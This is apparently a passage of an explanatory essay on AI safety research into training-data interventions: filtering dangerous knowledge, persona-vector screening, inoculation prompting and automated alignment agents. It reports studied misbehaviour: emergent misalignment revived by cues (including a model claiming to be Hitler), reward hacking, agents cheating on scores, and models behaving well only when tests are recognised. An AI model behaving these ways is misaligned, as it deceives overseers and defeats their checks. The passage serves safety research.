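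The size of the genetic effect made no significant difference. A variant may change a trait only slightly because it changes a gene's activity only slightly, whereas a drug can act on that gene's protein much more strongly. The usual example is *HMGCR*, the gene for the protein that statins block to lower cholesterol. A cause that explains little of the difference among people can therefore still be a good place to intervene.

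Researchers discovered most of the genetic support after the drug programmes had started, so it rarely guided the choice of target. However, *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019) found that for genes behind single-gene disorders, the link with approval also held for later trials. When studies link many genes to a disease, most of those genes have not led to a drug. Larger studies of type 2 diabetes added 645 genes to the 217 already known, and only two of the new ones were targets of approved drugs. Companies have tested only about 1 percent of genetically supported combinations of gene and disease in patients, which partly explains the low yield.

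### Filtering what a model reads

To keep a model from learning a subject, a developer can remove that subject from its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for knowledge related to biological weapons, training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. The strictest version removed all the flagged documents, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a small classifier in the last phase of training to keep flagged documents that it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training.

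On questions where the models could not compare the possible answers, the filtered ones scored at chance level, with no apparent loss of unrelated knowledge. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, on 300 million tokens, meant to teach them the subject again. Safeguards added after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt.

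Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They labelled medical tokens in sample texts using features from a sparse autoencoder, then trained a small classifier on these labels to mark medical tokens in the rest of the corpus. The most effective version replaced each marked token with a placeholder. On medical text, their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents was much less effective, and only reduced performance to that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models.

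The classifier detects medical content, which is not quite the same as the tokens that make a model better at medicine. Rathi and Radford accept that some influential tokens may get through. For a subject this broad, though, describing the content was evidently a good enough substitute for listing the causes.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the data, but not for tendencies such as toxicity. Other groups had removed toxic text before pretraining and found that, after safety training, their models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. One proposed reason is that a model has to recognise abuse to avoid it.

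### Screening fine-tuning examples

For propensities, developers can instead look inside the model at persona directions, such as the one for "evil". According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a program can extract such a direction, or persona vector, from only a plain-language description of the trait.

Kowal and colleagues compared two quick ways of using such a vector *v* to score a training example with prompt *x* and answer *y*:

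vector filter: *v* · *a*(*x*, *y*)

projection difference: *v* · [*a*(*x*, *y*) − *a*(*x*, *y*′)]

Here *a* is the model's internal activity and *y*′ is the answer the model would have given before fine-tuning. If the training answer and the model's own answer both score 7, the difference is zero, and the example contains nothing new for the model to learn about this trait. For 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, the projection difference 142 seconds and ordinary influence functions 1,161 seconds. When Kowal and colleagues removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained, the two faster methods often worked about as well as influence functions.

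These shortcuts make sense if a single mediator accounts for most of the effect, but they would miss examples that act through another direction. Filtering is also less effective when all the examples are bad, as Paulo and colleagues found with the career advice.

### Inoculation prompting

A month before Tan posted his agenda for finding the complete set of causes, he and his colleagues published a method that does not require listing them (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025, *Inoculation Prompting*). They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model picks up both habits. In one version, they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left it out when they tested the model. The model then answered in English, though still often in capitals.

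They think the instruction works by making the Spanish unsurprising. If it raises the probability *p* of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.95, the factor 1 − *p* in the word's gradient falls from 0.99 to 0.05, so the example does much less to make the model speak Spanish in general.

Inoculation also reduces emergent misalignment. When each training example began with "You are a malicious, evil assistant", models trained on insecure code still learned to write it but showed far less broad misalignment. The same sentence worked for two other datasets, but a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention the fault in the code failed. A developer therefore must be able to describe the unwanted trait but doesn't need to know which examples cause it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently confirmed that inoculation reduces the misalignment that models develop when they learn to game their scoring in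 reinforcement learning. Teaching models the same excuse for gaming through made-up documents did not help.

However, the misalignment can come back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested several remedies with ordinary questions and then with questions that resembled the training data.

| Training | Cue in the test | Misaligned answers without cue | With cue |
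|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | A fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | Format the answer as a Python string | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Format the answer as a Python string | almost 0% | 0.4% |
| Insecure code presented as teaching material | A teacher's request | almost 0% | 7.1% |
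| Answers matching Hitler's biography, with inoculation | The inoculation prompt | 6% | 13% |

The first three rows are for GPT-4o and the last two for GPT-4.1. In the fourth row, Betley and colleagues' original tests had suggested that the educational framing prevented broad misalignment. In the last row, the researchers had inoculated the model with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When asked its name, the model almost never claimed to be Hitler without this instruction, but nearly always did with it. It often did so even when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

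*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) partly explains why some prompts revive a suppressed behaviour. The most effective prompts put the model in an internal state close to the one the inoculation prompt produces, and this closeness predicts their strength better than similarity of wording does. A newer variant of inoculation, described in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), marks the bad data with an invented token, but prompts containing the token still increase misalignment.

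The remedies are still worth using because they usually lower misalignment even when a cue is present. Inoculation leaves less misalignment when a model trains on its own answers, as in reinforcement learning. After GPT-4.1 was trained to tell obvious lies, 12 percent of its answers with the exact inoculation prompt were misaligned if it had trained on its own answers, compared with 22 percent if it had trained on another model's.

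### Trial and error by AI agents

Developers can also search for remedies without a theory of what causes the problem. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports that AI agents at Anthropic reduced ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics chip and received scores on three to five benchmarks. It could repeat this process for up to 48 hours. Each benchmark score was the share of the gap to perfect performance that the method closed, so going from 60 to 80 percent counted as 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any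 benchmark fails to improve. With two benchmarks, for example, scores of 0.8 and 0.2 would give √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4.

For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For almost all failures, it also did better in longer conversations where another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour. The variety of tests was important, because searching with a single benchmark did not produce improvements that generalized.

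Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas. On the seven failures the researchers chose to work on, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts. A monitor detected cheating in 2.4 percent of the attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method to get a better score by chance.

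In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples raised the early version's alignment score to 65 percent, close to the released version's 72 percent. This did not require knowing why the early version misbehaved.

### What data attribution adds

If screening, inoculation and blind search can all change behaviour, it is unclear what tracing that behaviour to training examples adds. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that the distinctive use of attribution is explanation. A ranking of documents is useful only for the training run that produced it, but a property that explains the ranking can guide the choice of data for other models and corpora.

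The main example is an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the 10 percent of documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced it by at most 10 percent. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33 percent but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores mixed toxic passages with common function words and stray tokens in harmless text. Coalson and colleagues then separated these and, during pretraining, penalised only dense clusters of high-scoring tokens, which made up about 2 percent of all tokens. Toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its earlier level, and the same choice of tokens worked for models of up to a billion parameters.

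O'Brien and colleagues doubted that filtering could control certain propensities, including toxicity. Toxicity seems to respond to data interventions that are precise enough, although this intervention trained the model against the chosen tokens rather than just leaving them out.

Matlin and colleagues caution that a successful intervention does not prove the explanation behind it. The toxicity experiment also does not show that the property would carry over to a different corpus, or that attribution is worth the compute when a less demanding classifier might do as well. They report no experiments of their own, but say their position fails if, on new corpora, rules derived from attribution do not beat ways of selecting data that need less compute, counting the compute used to discover the rules. Chen, Luo and Pan's work on induction heads slightly supports their position, because the kind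 of text identified in one model also helped larger ones.

### Laws for aggregates

A general theory is an alternative to both listing causes and relying on trial and error. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares AI with the steam engine, which engineers at first improved by tinkering. In 1817, a boiler explosion at Norwich killed ten people, and a parliamentary committee recommended safety valves and pressure tests. Thermodynamics, which describes steam without tracking its molecules, came decades later. Hoogland thinks AI safety is still at the stage of valves and tests, and wants a theory of generalization equivalent to thermodynamics.

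In thermodynamics, a system held at a fixed temperature settles where its free energy is lowest, which involves a trade-off between energy and entropy. In singular learning theory, an ideal learner settles in the region of weights with the lowest

free energy ≈ *n* × loss + *λ* ln *n*

where *n* is the number of examples and *λ* measures complexity. The earlier formula for the odds between a simple and an accurate solution is the difference between two such free energies. To find *λ*, we ask how much room there is around the best weights. The volume of weights whose loss is within *ε* of the best grows in proportion to *ε*^*λ*. With one weight and a loss of *w*², a tolerance of 0.0001 allows any *w* between −0.01 and 0.01, and *λ* is ½. With a loss of *w*⁴, it allows −0.1 to 0.1, which is ten times as much room, and *λ* is only ¼.

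The theory also underlies the rule that Wang and Murfet used to choose training data. For any measured property of the model, such as how easily users can talk it out of its rules,

change in the property ≈ susceptibility × change in the data

The rule has the same form as the breeder's equation, with one measured sensitivity in place of a long list of causes, and it has similar limits. It is accurate for small changes around the training data. Hoogland hopes a second correction term will be enough for larger changes, but nobody knows whether it will. He also concedes that the theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, so researchers have to check each prediction on networks trained in the usual way. Wang and Murfet controlled a circuit in a tiny model, and much work remains before anyone could control honesty in a commercial one.

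### Behaviour that nobody has measured

Each of these methods needs a measurable target, such as wool weight, loss on medical text or a deception score. Each is also most reliable in conditions similar to those in which it was tuned. Sycophancy meets these requirements fairly well. They are hardest to meet for behaviour that is rare, hidden or outside every test, which is the behaviour that made Tan want a complete account.

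Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000. A test of 1,000 conversations has a 1 percent chance of catching it, and a developer would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95 percent chance. At 10 million conversations a day, the model would fail about 100 times daily. If the test finds no failures, the score already looks perfect, and trial and error can't improve it. Chen and colleagues write that without a benchmark, agents have "nothing to hill-climb against".

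Hidden behaviour is worse, because a search for methods may select for it. A method that teaches a model to behave well only in situations that look like tests can score as high as one that removes the problem. Dubiński and colleagues produced models of roughly this kind without trying to deceive anyone. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of a related problem in alignment research, which may contain systematic errors that nobody notices when neither humans nor AI agents can reliably judge it. Developers may then become confident in a model that is not safe.

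A complete list of causes would not help developers predict behaviour they can't measure, because each entry would give the effect of a cause on some measured behaviour φ. A developer who has never seen a model scheme, for example, can't rank documents by how much they contribute to scheming. Extending what developers can measure is more useful, and Chen and colleagues suggest several ways to do so. One is to train a forecaster on earlier generations of models, so that it learns to predict the failures of the next. Others are to estimate the probability of very rare events without waiting for them to happen, and to turn a few transcripts of a new failure into a realistic test. Filtering training data also gives some protection in situations nobody has tested, since a model can't use facts that it never learned and that nobody supplies.

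This reply is convincing for rare failures and for many untested ones. It is weaker for a model that can recognise a test, because more tests of the same kind would not reveal how the model behaves outside them. To predict that behaviour, a developer would need to know something about how the model works. Gao and colleagues did this on a tiny scale when they worked out how a network counts brackets and used its method to correctly predict a mistake.
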